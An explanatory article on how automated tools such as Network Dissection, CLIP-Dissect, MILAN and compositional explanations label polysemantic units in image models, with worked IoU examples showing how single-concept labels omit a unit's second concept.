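# Single-concept labels for polysemantic neurons in image models

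## Units, concepts and what polysemantic means

An image model is a neural network that takes in a picture and computes something from it, such as a category, a caption or the answer to a question. The network is arranged in layers, each made up of many *units*. A unit is a single neuron or, in a convolutional network (which slides the same small filters over every part of a picture), a single channel, which is the output of one filter. The number that a unit outputs is its *activation*. Training adjusts the network as a whole to do its task well and doesn't assign roles to individual units, so researchers have to find out afterwards what each one responds to.

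Automated tools do much of this work. A tool records a unit's activations on a large set of images and returns a *single-concept label*, a short name for the unit such as "airplane" or "dog". A *concept* is any nameable property of an image or of a region in it, such as an object, a part, a colour or a kind of scene. These labels are useful because a large network has too many units for anyone to inspect by eye. But many units are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond strongly to several unrelated concepts, so a single label describes only part of what they respond to.

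### A unit that responds to airplanes

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, examined a version of VGG-16, a standard convolutional network, that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. Its last convolutional layer has 512 units. For each photograph, each unit outputs a 14 × 14 grid of activations, one for each position in the picture, called its *activation map*. The values in unit 150's map tend to be high where there is an airplane.

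The *probing dataset* is the set of images on which someone records a unit's activations to label it. The *top-activating images* are the images in that set that activate the unit most. Looking at a handful of them is the quickest way to get a first idea of what a unit responds to. The 2020 paper prints five of them beside each label it illustrates.

Unit 150 is a good first example because "airplane" was never among the training labels. Five of the 365 scene classes relate to aviation (airfield, airport terminal, hangar, landing deck, runway), and photographs in those classes don't always contain a plane. The unit still detects planes. Bau and colleagues checked this on ImageNet, a separate collection with labelled objects, using only the unit's peak activation on each image. A threshold of 23.4 separated the two airplane classes, "airliner" and "warplane", from the other objects with 85.6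 percent balanced accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

### Network Dissection, step by step

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced the procedure that produces the name "airplane". It treats every unit as if it marked the parts of an image where one concept appears, and measures how accurately the unit does this.

This requires images in which the concepts are already outlined. The probing dataset, Broden (short for "broadly and densely labeled"), merges several existing collections. It covers 1,197 concepts, including 584 objects, 468 scenes and 11 colours. Most of the labels apply to individual pixels, but scene and texture labels apply to whole images. A pixel can have several labels. For example, a pixel on a black cat's leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black". The procedure for a unit $k$ is as follows.

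1. Pass every Broden image $\mathbf{x}$ through the network and collect the unit's activations $a_k$ at all positions. Find the threshold $T_k$ that only the top 0.5 percent of them exceed, so that $P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005$.
2. Stretch each activation map to the resolution of the annotations, blending smoothly between neighbouring values, and mark every pixel at or above $T_k$. The marked pixels form the unit's mask, $M_k(\mathbf{x})$.
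3. Compare this mask with the annotated mask $L_c(\mathbf{x})$ of every concept $c$. The measure is *intersection over union* (IoU), the area that the two masks share divided by the area that they cover together.
4. Keep the concept with the highest IoU as the unit's label.

The formula for the third step is

$$\text{IoU}(k,c) = \frac{\sum_{\mathbf{x}} I_{k,c}(\mathbf{x})}{\sum_{\mathbf{x}} U_{k,c}(\mathbf{x})}$$

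where $I_{k,c}(\mathbf{x})$ is the number of pixels of image $\mathbf{x}$ that lie in both masks, and $U_{k,c}(\mathbf{x})$ the number that lie in at least one of them. The sums run over the images that have at least one label of the same category as $c$, so a picture that nobody annotated for textures does not count against a texture.

A score of 1 means that the two regions coincide, and 0 means that they never overlap. Real scores are low, and the 2017 paper reports a unit as a detector if it scores above 0.04. Scores are low partly because the activation threshold makes every unit's mask cover roughly 0.5 percent of all pixels. A concept that covers 5 percent of the pixels can reach an IoU of at most 0.1, even if the unit is active on nothing else. A rare concept that covers 0.05 percent of the pixels has the same limit, even if it lies entirely inside the mask. IoU therefore depends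 on how much of the dataset a concept covers as well as on how selective the unit is.

This is why unit 150 can be a decent airplane detector with an IoU of only 9.0 percent. (That figure comes from the 2020 variant of the procedure, which marks the top 1 percent of activations and takes its outlines from a segmentation network, a model that assigns pixels to objects. The segmentation network is itself rough, with a mean IoU of 23.4 percent on objects.)

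The procedure scores each unit against 1,197 concepts, and the fourth step keeps only the top-ranked one. Bau and colleagues knew that a unit might detect several concepts. They chose the top-ranked label "for the purpose of our analysis", which was to compare whole networks by counting how many different concepts the units of a layer match. One label per unit is enough for that count, but it is much less clear that one label is enough to explain what a given unit does.

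Broden's vocabulary is another limit, because a unit that matches an understandable concept will still score badly if Broden lacks that concept. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) repeat this point in the journal version of the work, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*.

The 2017 paper tested the automatic labels with paid raters, who saw 15 images per unit with the most active patches highlighted and voted on whether a phrase described most of the patches. The network was a scene-recognition version of AlexNet, an older convolutional network. In its last convolutional layer, 71 percent of the automatic labels passed, compared with 91 percent of the descriptions that people had written. In the first layer, the figures were 37 and 82 percent. These results cover only the units on whose meaning the raters had agreed beforehand, 194 of 256 in the last layer, so they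 leave out the units that are hardest to name, among which polysemantic units are probably over-represented.

Individual units match nameable concepts far better than random directions do, which is a reason to label them. Bau and colleagues tested this by rotating the activation space of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, so that each new axis blended the 256 original units. The rotation loses no information, and a network that undoes it afterwards gives exactly the same outputs, but the number of distinct concepts that the axes matched fell by 80 percent. This result counts against an older view that a random mixture of units is as interpretable as any single unit. It doesn't show that each unit matches only one concept.

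### Polysemantic units and three look-alikes

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes polysemantic neurons as ones that "respond to multiple unrelated inputs". Its example is unit 4e:55 of InceptionV1, another image classifier, which responds to cat faces, fronts of cars and cat legs. The front of a car looks a bit like a face, so Olah and colleagues checked for a shared feature using feature visualization, a technique that adjusts an artificial image step by step to increase the unit's activation. The resulting images contained cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, with no feature common to all of them.

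"Unrelated" carries the weight in this definition. Plenty of units have top-activating images that look like a jumble and are not polysemantic at all.

Sometimes the images vary because one concept has many appearances. InceptionV1 also has a unit for dog heads, which responds to them in different poses. The 2017 article *Feature Visualization* makes the same point about whole classes, noting that a network that recognises dogs should respond both to close-ups of faces and to wider shots in profile. The pictures differ a good deal, but "dog" is a complete description of them. Olah and colleagues suggest testing the dog-head unit by rendering a 3D model of a dog's head from many angles and checking whether the unit keeps responding.

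A harder case is a coherent idea that has no ordinary name. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) searched for logical combinations of Broden concepts that match a unit's mask, and for one unit they found "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". The pictures share vertical rails, but Broden has no annotation for vertical rails, so the search combined objects that happen to have them. Some units in the early layers of InceptionV1 similarly puzzled Olah and colleagues until the team found that they respond to fine detail on one side and smooth, blurry areas on the other, a useful cue for where an object ends and an out-of-focus background begins. A list of concepts that look unrelated can therefore be a sign of a poor vocabulary rather than of a polysemantic unit.

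Other units respond to a general category. Network Dissection labels unit 106 of the network that Mu and Andreas studied "bullring", although the unit responds to many kinds of sports fields, including pitches, tennis courts and baseball stadiums. The label is wrong, or at least far too narrow, but the responses still fit a single concept. Bau and colleagues report a unit in GoogLeNet that is active on horses and dogs, which they also interpret as a generalisation. If the unit represents four-legged animals, it should also respond to cows and sheep. If it doesn't, "horses and dogs" is the more accurate description.

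People have mostly told these cases apart by looking at images and using their own judgement. Mu and Andreas did this for a random sample of 128 units and judged 31 percent polysemantic. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a stricter definition in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of work on the internals of neural networks. They call a unit polysemantic only if two distinct concepts each produce a large activation and changing those activations changes the model's behaviour with respect to both. A unit that is active on cars but has no effect on how the network handles them would not qualify. Network Dissection cannot make this distinction because it records activations without intervening on them.

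### How many concepts is "airplane and airport"?

In *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) encountered the counting problem in LLaVA 1.5, a 2023 model that takes images and text as input. For each unit, they collected the 50 strongest responses among some 23,000 image-description pairs. One unit responds to airplanes and airports in both images and text. They present it as having a single meaning, but concede that "airplane" and "airport" could be counted as two concepts or combined into one, "aviation". They class another unit, which responds to donuts and carrots, as polysemantic.

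Donuts and carrots can be counted as two concepts or as one, food. Almost any pair can be merged under a broad enough word, and almost any unit can be split by using narrower ones. Even 4e:55, which responds to cat faces, cat legs and car fronts, has three concepts, or two if "cat" is one. *Feature Visualization* had given a different list for what appears to be the same unit: two types of animal faces, and car bodies.

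A reasonable rule is to accept a broader concept as a label only if it predicts responses nobody has looked at yet. "Aviation" is a fair label if the LLaVA unit also responds to helicopters and hangars. "Food" is a fair label for the other unit if it also responds to pizza and apples. Otherwise, the label should name donuts and carrots separately. The rule doesn't settle every case, since a unit may respond to some foods and not others, but it makes part of the dispute about words measurable.

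Definitions of "polysemantic" differ on how different the concepts must be. Barez and colleagues require "distinct" concepts, so the airplane and airport unit is polysemantic, provided the causal condition holds. Olah and colleagues say "unrelated", so the same unit hardly qualifies. The second definition is more useful for judging labels, because a single word describes the airplane and airport unit fairly well, but no comparable word exists for cats and cars.

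An automated tool's list of concepts determines in advance what counts as one concept. The Broden list merges synonyms, ignores positions such as "left" and "top", and leaves out 29 overly general terms, such as "machine" for a car. The 2020 version of Network Dissection instead adds the top, bottom, left and right half of each object as separate concepts. A unit that is active on the upper halves of cars can only be labeled "car" with the older list, but the same unit can get a more exact label with the newer one. The number of concepts a unit is said to have therefore depends on the list used.

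### Why units mix concepts

Researchers reported mixed units before the usual explanation for them appeared. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, mentions that Nguyen and colleagues noted image units with unrelated responses in 2016. The 2017 account of the unit for animal faces and cars already concluded that neurons may be the wrong thing to label. Most researchers now start from *superposition*, the idea that a network represents more features than it has units. A layer of 512 units cannot reserve a unit for each of thousands of features, but it can give each feature its own direction in the space of activations, which is a pattern across many units. These directions are close enough to perpendicular that they interfere only a little. Every unit then takes part in several patterns and responds to several unrelated things. Barez and colleagues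 caution that this remains a hypothesis and that polysemantic units are not proof of it. They cite Lecomte and colleagues, who showed in 2024 that such units can arise even when there are enough units for each feature to have its own.

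## What a one-phrase label leaves out

A labelling tool can lose a unit's second concept in several ways. It may score both concepts and keep only the higher-scoring one. It may use only the unit's strongest activations, which can all come from one concept. Or it may look for a description that fits every selected image, when an accurate name for either concept wouldn't fit them all. CLIP-Dissect and MILAN, two well-known tools from 2022, do all of these things. Barez and colleagues count both among the early methods built on the assumption that some units respond to a single concept. The assumption is true of some units, but the tools give every unit the same kind of label, so a reader can't tell which labels are complete.

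### Keeping only the best match

Network Dissection keeps only the concept with the highest IoU. Suppose that a unit is active at 1,000 positions in the probing dataset, 500 of them on snow and 500 on dogs. Snow covers 2,000 positions in total, and dogs cover a separate 2,000. The score for "snow" is

$$\text{IoU}(\text{snow}) = \frac{500}{1000 + 2000 - 500} = 0.20$$

The neuron labeled "snow, 0.20" also scores 0.20 for "dog." Both scores are well above the 0.04 that Network Dissection requires, so either concept would count as a detection on its own. In a near-tie, a handful of positions determines which one becomes the label. Someone who reads only the label can't tell that another concept scored just as well.

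Now suppose that the label may name both concepts:

$$\text{IoU}(\text{snow OR dog}) = \frac{1000}{1000 + 4000 - 1000} = 0.25$$

"Snow" covers half of the unit's activity and "snow OR dog" covers all of it, but IoU rises only from 0.20 to 0.25. The gain is small because adding "dog" brings in 1,500 positions where there is a dog and the unit is inactive, along with the 500 active positions that "snow" missed.

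With an uneven split, the incomplete label can score higher than the complete one. If $s$ of the 1,000 active positions are on snow, "snow" scores $s/(3000 - s)$, which exceeds the 0.25 for "snow OR dog" when $s$ is above 600. With 700 positions on snow and 300 on dogs, "snow" scores 0.30, so a tool that maximises IoU returns "snow" alone even if "snow OR dog" is among its candidate labels. Printing the runners-up too would be an easy improvement, since "dog" still scores 0.11 here.

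### CLIP-Dissect: one word for 100 images

*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) removed the need for images with outlined concepts. It uses CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and text to give matching images and texts similar vectors. The probing images therefore need no annotations, and the candidate concepts can be any list of words. Oikarinen and Weng mostly used the 20,000 most common English words.

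1. Use CLIP to measure how well each word fits each probing image.
2. Record the unit's activation on each image, averaged over all positions. (This discards where in the picture the unit was active.)
3. Compare the two sets of numbers and keep the word with the highest similarity.

The similarity measure that worked best is SoftWPMI, a soft version of weighted pointwise mutual information. With the weight on its last term set to 1, as in the paper's experiments, the score of a word $t$ is

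$$\text{score}(t) = \sum_i \log\bigl(1 - w_i + w_i\,p(t \mid x_i)\bigr) - \log p(t)$$

where $p(t \mid x_i)$ is the probability that CLIP assigns to the word for image $x_i$. These probabilities add up to 1 over the whole word list. The weight $w_i$ is 0.998 for the top-activating image, falls steadily to 0.97 for the 100th, and is 0 for all the others. The last term subtracts the word's typical score across the units of the layer, which lowers words that fit every unit.

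A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, so one bad match lowers the whole score. An image that the word doesn't fit at all multiplies the product by 0.03 if it is ranked 100th and by 0.002 if it is ranked first. Suppose that 50 of the 100 images show snow and 50 show dogs, mixed evenly through the ranking, and that CLIP gives "snow" a probability of 0.9 on the snow images and almost 0 on the others. Ignoring the last term, a vaguer word such as "outdoors" scores higher than "snow" once it reaches a probability of about 0.1 on every image. The last term lowers the scores of vague words, but only if they also suit many other units. Either way, the label is a single word. Oikarinen and Weng tried pairs of words and describe the first results as promising but slow to compute and inconsistent.

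The main test in CLIP-Dissect supports its focus on the images that activate a unit most strongly. The test labels the output units of ResNet-50, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. Each output unit stands for one of 1,000 classes, so the right label is known. With the class names as candidates, SoftWPMI, which gives the top images the most weight, found the right label for 95 percent of the units. Plain cosine similarity, which takes all the images into account, found it for 15.9 percent. But each output unit has exactly one correct name by construction, so this test cannot show whether a tool leaves out a second concept.

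Hidden units have no known correct labels, so two evaluators compared the labels of randomly chosen units with the 10 images that most activated each unit. On average, about 65 percent of the labels matched. Oikarinen and Weng estimate that 20 to 30 percent of units have no simple explanation. They also acknowledge that a unit may do different things at different levels of activation, and that their method will mostly miss this.

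### MILAN: one caption for 15 images

MILAN, short for "mutual-information-guided linguistic annotation of neurons", produces a short caption instead of choosing a word from a list. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*. It represents a unit by its 15 top-activating images and highlights the regions where the activation is in the unit's top 1 percent. The team paid crowd workers to describe such sets for about 20,000 units from seven networks, with three workers per unit, and trained a captioning model on the answers. For a new set of images $E$, MILAN searches for the caption $d$ that maximises

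$$\log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d)$$

The first term measures how likely a person is to describe these images with this caption. The second, with $\lambda = 0.2$, lowers the score of captions that people would write for any unit. The search ranks 50 candidates to which the captioning model assigns high probability and returns one.

The paper describes the workers' task as saying what the image regions have in common. Workers actually received broader instructions to summarize everything in the highlighted regions in one sentence, with a note that the regions might show "several different things". Many workers listed several things, such as "plaid shirts and trees" or "whiskers of animals and flowers", but others looking at the same pictures did not. For one unit, the three descriptions were a list ("chains, poles and animals"), a shared property ("long, thin objects") and a single item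 ("brown snakes").

The training captions often contain the second concept, so much of the loss must happen in the captioning model. Hernandez and colleagues report that MILAN misses the cupcakes for a unit that responds to dog faces and cupcakes. Both were visible in the 15 images, so the choice of images didn't cause the omission. In a random sample of outputs, "green animals and plants" became "Grass", and "fruit, insects, food" became "Food". MILAN's captions average 2.7 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 4.5 for the human ones, which leaves little room for a list.

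A one-phrase label can still name two concepts, and MILAN's sometimes do. One caption for a unit in ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, mentions both animals and vehicles. Hernandez and colleagues used this caption to fool the network by pasting a military vehicle into an unrelated photograph, which the network then classified as an amphibian. Someone with only the label "animals" would have had no reason to try a vehicle.

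### What the top-activating images miss

The cupcakes appeared in the top images, but the problem is harder when the second concept produces only weaker activations. ResNet-50 unit 136, for example, responds most strongly to snow and skiing and less strongly to dogs, so even a careful description of its top 15 images will not include dogs.

It is still unclear how common this is. *DUNE* (2026), a method for splitting polysemantic units into their parts, assumes instead that a unit's different concepts do appear among the regions that activate it most. It collects single positions or image patches rather than whole images, and a larger collection may capture more concepts. The assumption is plausible for units like the dog-and-cupcake one, but wrong for units like 136 unless the collection is very large.

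An appendix to *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) gave some evidence of the problem. Oikarinen and Weng took the units with the clearest labels and sampled images from the top 0.1, 1 and 5 percent of each unit's activations. The labels fitted the top 0.1 percent well, but many images from the wider ranges showed quite different things. Colour labels held up better than object labels. Oikarinen and Weng point out that the mismatch is partly due to a shortage of matching images. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 images, 50 for each class, so even a perfect detector of one class runs out of matching images after the top 0.1 percent.

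### The Top Impact experiment

If weak activations had no effect on the network, it would hardly matter that labels ignore them. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a unit's effect comes from its top images. They took ResNet-50, set one channel at a time to 0, which is called *ablating* it, and recorded how the network's output changed on each image of the ImageNet validation set. The impact of unit $k$ on image $x$ is

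$$I_k(x) = \frac{\Delta\text{Acc}_k(x) - \Delta L_k(x)}{2}$$

Here $\Delta\text{Acc}_k(x)$ is the unit's contribution to classifying the image correctly, as a fraction of the network's total correct answers. $\Delta L_k(x)$ is its contribution to the loss (the measure of error used in training), as a fraction of the total loss. A positive impact means that the unit helps. *Top Impact* is the share of the total that comes from the fraction $\beta$ of images with the highest activations:

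$$TI_k(\beta) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{\beta N} |I_k(x_{(i)})|}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} |I_k(x_j)|}$$

where $N$ is the number of images and $x_{(i)}$ is the image with the $i$-th highest activation. If every image mattered equally, Top Impact would simply equal $\beta$. The averages were as follows.

| Top-activating images | Equal share | First layer | Layer 4 (last block) | All units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
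| 15 | 0.03% | 0.05% | 0.32% | 0.26% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 0.32% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| 5,000 (a tenth) | 10% | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| 25,000 (half) | 50% | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

The 15 images that MILAN uses account for 0.26 percent of an average unit's effect, and the 100 that CLIP-Dissect uses account for 1.5 percent. Even the top tenth of all images accounts for less than a third. The top 15 images account for little of the total because there are so few of them, but their share is on average almost nine times what it would be if every image contributed equally, and more than ten times in layer 4. Oikarinen and Weng's conclusion that the effect is spread "quite evenly" over the inputs is therefore too strong for the later layers.

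The definition may also overstate the role of weak activations. The formula adds up absolute values, so small changes in opposite directions never cancel. Over tens of thousands of images, tiny fluctuations can add up to a large share of the total, even if none of them reflects anything meaningful the unit does.

The experiment is only indirect evidence about polysemanticity, because it measures how much of a unit's effect lies outside its top images, not what the other images show. A unit that responded only to dogs, but to some much more strongly than to others, could produce the same numbers. The experiment does establish that a second concept could account for much of a unit's effect without appearing in the top 15 or 100 images. Finding out whether there is one requires looking at images that activate the unit more weakly. Oikarinen and Weng did this for a number of units and found that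 these images were often very different from the top ones, as with unit 136.

### Labels from top activations since 2025

Later work has criticised this practice, but it continues. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) point out that earlier human studies asked raters only whether a label matched the top-activating images. Their own study instead estimated the correlation between a unit's activation and the presence of the labelled concept across all images. Rating every image would have cost about $600 per label, so they selected the most informative images and corrected for the selection.

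Linear explanations did best overall on this measure on two vision models, beating recent descriptions written by language models. A linear explanation is a weighted sum of several concepts, fitted to the whole range of a neuron's activations. The result is consistent with the case against labels based only on the highest activations. However, linear explanations differ from most of their rivals both in using all the activations and in naming several concepts, so it's unclear how much each difference helped. Another reservation is that the method and the study come from the same research group.

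Top images remain the usual starting point in 2026. *LINE* (2026), a labelling method based on a language model, still uses CLIP-Dissect as a baseline across five models. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026), a vision-language model classifies each unit as polysemantic or monosemantic (responding to one concept) from a grid of its top 20 images. The paper includes checks on the number of images and a held-out prediction test. Still, a concept that activates a unit only moderately won't appear in the grid, so the unit is likely to be classified as monosemantic.

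### Narrow names and umbrella names

A single phrase that stands for two concepts tends to be either too narrow or too broad. A *narrow* label, like "snow" for the unit above, names one concept accurately and omits the other. An *umbrella* label, like "outdoors", covers everything the unit responds to, but also a great deal that it doesn't.

The way a tool scores its labels affects whether they are more likely to be too broad or too narrow. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with six pictures (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and an imaginary unit that is active only on the pets. *Recall* is the share of the unit's active images that show the concept. Both "pet" and "animal" have a recall of 1, so recall can't rule out "animal", which is too broad. *Precision* is the share of the concept's images on which the unit is active.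 It is 1 for "pet", "dog" and "cat", so it can't rule out the last two, which are too narrow. Of these four labels, "pet" has the highest IoU.

The same measures apply to the unit for snow and dogs. Suppose "outdoors" covers 20,000 positions, including all 1,000 where the unit is active.

| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| snow | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| outdoors | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
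| snow OR dog | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If the label must be a single word, "snow" scores best on IoU and "outdoors" scores best on recall. Checking a label against the top-activating images tests only recall, so raters who do this will approve broad labels like "outdoors". MILAN and CLIP-Dissect also search for a description that fits the top images, but both include a term that penalises generic descriptions.

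Labels for real units show both errors, sometimes for the same unit. The appendix of *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* shows randomly selected ResNet-50 units, including one whose linear explanation includes lemurs and cups. CLIP-Dissect labels it "madagascar", which fits the lemurs, and MILAN labels it "Animals", which is far too broad and still leaves out the cups. Another unit's linear explanation includes crustaceans and wind instruments. CLIP-Dissect labels it "lobster", Network Dissection "hand" and MILAN "Human hands". People hold both lobsters and clarinets, so hands may be part of what the unit detects, or they may just appear in many of the same photographs. The three labels aren't enough to determine which, but their disagreement suggests that each may describe only part of the unit.

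Labels that are too broad are easier to notice than labels that are too narrow. For a unit that a person had described as "sea life", MILAN returned "Similar color patterns", which is obviously uninformative. A narrow label looks correct because it is specific and matches the pictures printed beside it, so readers have no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

What a label omits matters most when people search labels instead of reading them one by one. Hernandez and colleagues used MILAN to check whether networks trained on photographs with blurred faces still develop units for faces. They searched the captions for "face", "head", "nose", "eyes" and "mouth", inspected the matching units by hand, and found 142 that respond to faces, compared with 213 in networks trained on ordinary photographs. Inspecting the matches removes units that the captions wrongly describe as face units. But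 the search misses any unit that responds to both faces and something else if its caption mentions only the other thing, so both counts are probably too low.

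## Labels built from AND, OR and NOT

A single-concept label cannot include a unit's second concept. Mu and Andreas replaced it with a *compositional explanation*, a logical formula that joins several concepts with AND, OR and NOT. They kept the rest of Network Dissection, including the unit's mask, the annotated images and the IoU score, but expanded the set of candidate labels, so "snow OR dog" is now a candidate alongside "snow" and "dog".

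Their network was a ResNet-18 that sorts photographs into the 365 scene classes of the Places365 dataset. They labelled the 512 units of its last convolutional layer using probing images from ADE20k, one of the collections that make up Broden. ADE20k has 1,105 concepts, divided into scenes, objects, parts and colours.

### How the search builds a formula

The definition of a formula is inductive, meaning that it builds long formulas out of shorter ones. It has two rules.

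1. Every concept on the list is a formula.
2. Joining two formulas with AND or OR, or putting NOT in front of one, gives another formula.

Applying the second rule repeatedly gives formulas of any length. Each formula has its own mask. A pixel lies in the mask of "water OR river" if it has either annotation, and in the mask of "NOT blue" if it lacks the annotation "blue". The best explanation of unit $k$ is the formula $L$ whose mask has the highest IoU with the unit's mask:

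$$\text{label}(k) = \arg\max_{L} \text{IoU}(k, L)$$

No computer could try every formula. If each step can attach any of the 1,105 concepts with OR, AND or AND NOT, there are more than $10^{34}$ ways to write a formula with ten concepts, although many are equivalent. Mu and Andreas therefore used *beam search*, which keeps a short list of the best formulas so far and extends only those.

1. Score every single concept and keep the 10 with the highest IoU.
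2. Extend each of the 10 with every concept on the list and score the results.
3. Keep the best 10 of the new formulas.
4. Repeat the second and third steps up to the maximum length, then return the formula with the highest IoU.

On the same assumption, each round scores about 33,000 formulas, and a search up to length 10 scores about 300,000. This saves computation, but the search may discard a formula early that would have led to a better one. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) points out that nobody knows how far such results fall short of the best possible formula.

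Because the search keeps 10 formulas at each step instead of one, the final label can leave out the best single concept. For unit 9, the best single concept is "grass", with an IoU of 0.037, but the best formula of length three is "ball pit OR plaything OR kindergarten classroom", with an IoU of 0.050. A search that kept only the top formula at each step would have had to build on "grass".

Adding AND NOT slightly improves the label for unit 483. "Water" alone scores 0.14, "river" scores 0.08, "water OR river" scores 0.15, and "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" scores 0.16. "NOT blue" by itself scores only 0.004 because it covers almost every pixel, while the unit's mask covers only 0.5 percent of them. It helps in the formula because it excludes blue water, where the unit is mostly inactive. However, Mu and Andreas print 0.13 for the same formula in another figure, so the exact scores deserve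 little weight.

### From "bullring" to sports fields

Network Dissection labels unit 106 "bullring", with an IoU of only 0.05. The IoU rises to 0.12 with three concepts and 0.17 with ten. The ten-concept formula uses OR to join bullrings, pitches, baseball fields, baseball stadiums, batter's boxes, and courts for tennis, badminton and volleyball, then uses AND NOT to exclude football fields and railings.

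The formula has more than three times the score of the original label, which was one item from a long list. The eight places joined by OR have an obvious common description, "sports fields", but the search didn't produce that phrase because ADE20k has no such concept. A person has to read the eight places and supply it.

The two exclusions are harder to interpret. Mu and Andreas read the first literally and describe the unit as detecting sports fields except football fields. The second is probably less interesting, since railings surround many sports grounds and would lower the formula's score wherever they overlap with a scene label. Both exclusions raise the score, so the score can't be used to tell which of them reflects something distinctive about the unit.

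Across all 512 units, the mean IoU rises from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts, an increase of 68 percent. Longer formulas add little, so Mu and Andreas used a limit of ten for the rest of their analysis. Some increase is unavoidable, because a larger choice of formulas gives the search more chances to match any mask, including a meaningless one.

The averages hide large differences between units. Unit 30, which responds to porches, rises from 0.075 to 0.088 with three concepts and only to 0.089 with ten. Unit 16 rises from 0.031 to 0.064 and then to 0.112. Its first three concepts are an indoor ice rink, an indoor basketball court and a martial arts gym, which suggest that it detects sports halls. Mu and Andreas judged the unit polysemantic, but a limit of three concepts would have hidden this because windmills, hangars and fire escapes appear only in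 the longer formula.

Even at length ten, the region described by the formula and the unit's mask overlap on average in only a tenth of their combined area. Mu and Andreas suggest that the rest could be noise in the activations, errors by the units, or concepts missing from Broden. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) addresses the missing concepts by dropping the fixed list of annotated ones. The need for outlined concepts also limits which units the method can label. *CoSy* (2024), a paper on evaluating written explanations of units, notes that the method applies mainly to convolutional networks.

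Longer formulas also give more units their own label. With single concepts, 15 units are labelled "pool table", 12 "house" and 11 "corridor", and only 42 percent of the labels belong to just one unit. That share rises to 97 percent with three concepts, and with ten every unit has its own formula. Mu and Andreas conclude that units are much more specialised than Network Dissection suggests. They may be right, but the uniqueness of the formulas is weak evidence for this. With so many possible formulas, two units with almost identical responses would probably get different ones because of a few pixels.

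### What the 128 inspected units respond to

Mu and Andreas checked whether the formulas describe meaningful combinations by reading the length-ten formulas for a random sample of 128 units and examining each unit's images. They judged 88 units (69 percent) meaningful and 40 (31 percent) polysemantic, which they defined as responding to at least some unrelated concepts. They divided the meaningful units into three kinds. The examples below use formulas of length three.

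| Verdict | Units | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Related words, one visual idea | 50 | skyscraper OR lighthouse OR water tower; sink OR bathtub OR toilet |
| Unrelated words, one visual idea | 28 | cradle OR autobus OR fire escape; ball pit OR orchard OR bounce game |
| A narrower version of a concept | 10 | (water OR river) AND NOT blue; attic AND (NOT floor) AND (NOT bed) |
| Polysemantic | 40 | bakery OR bank vault OR shopfront; operating room OR castle OR bathroom |

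The formulas in the first row are the easiest to interpret. One lists skyscrapers, lighthouses and water towers, which are all tall structures, and the other lists bathroom fittings. A single-concept label would be too narrow for either unit, but a short phrase could describe each one.

The formula with the cradle belongs to unit 102, which detects vertical rails, a concept that Broden lacks. The formula scores 0.12, above the average for formulas of length ten. It describes fairly well where the unit is active, but someone who read it without the images would wrongly think that the unit responds to three separate things.

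The search can return such a list even when a suitable single concept is available. The best single concept for unit 32 is "red", with an IoU of 0.045. With three concepts, the search returns "fire station OR bullring OR boxing ring", which scores 0.058. Mu and Andreas summarise the unit as detecting "red things", so "red" was the better description here. The list scores higher because these places narrow down which red pixels activate the unit, but it leaves out what they have in common.

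In the third kind of meaningful unit, the formula narrows a concept instead of listing several. Unit 483 responds to water that isn't blue, so the label "water" would leave out the restriction. This error differs from omitting a second concept, and joining concepts only with OR could not correct it.

### Why OR leaves the question open

"Sink OR bathtub OR toilet", "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" and "operating room OR castle OR bathroom" have the same logical form. Mu and Andreas judged that the first two units each respond to one thing and that the third is polysemantic. The formulas can't show this difference, because OR only merges the masks of the concepts it joins. The search adds "castle" to "operating room" if castles bring in enough active pixels to outweigh the inactive ones, whether or not castles have anything to do with operating rooms.

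A program could compare the meanings of the words, but that would correct only some of the cases. In the sample of 128 units, 28 had unrelated words but a single visual idea, and 40 were polysemantic. If the human verdicts are correct, a rule that called every unit with unrelated words polysemantic would have been wrong at least two times in five.

A neuron can also be polysemantic when the words in its formula are related. The formula of length three for unit 34 is "child's room OR dorm room OR youth hostel", three kinds of place where people sleep, but Mu and Andreas judged the unit polysemantic because it responds to beds and to shelves. Such rooms often contain both, so a scene label that looks like a single coherent concept can cover two separate responses.

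Two units with similar formulas can also receive different descriptions. Units 3 and 17 both have long formulas that include auditoriums, conference centres, indoor cinemas, theatres and silver screens. Mu and Andreas describe unit 3 as detecting screens and unit 17 as detecting flat areas. They must have based the distinction on the images, since the formulas provide little basis for it.

The IoU score doesn't identify polysemantic units either. An appendix lists the verdicts for the first 40 units. Thirteen are polysemantic, about the same share as in the random sample. For those 13, the best single concept has an average IoU of 0.048, compared with 0.058 for the other 27. The two groups' scores overlap so much that they are of little use for sorting individual units. For example, unit 31, a polysemantic unit that responds to pool tables and other things, has the second-highest score of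 the 40.

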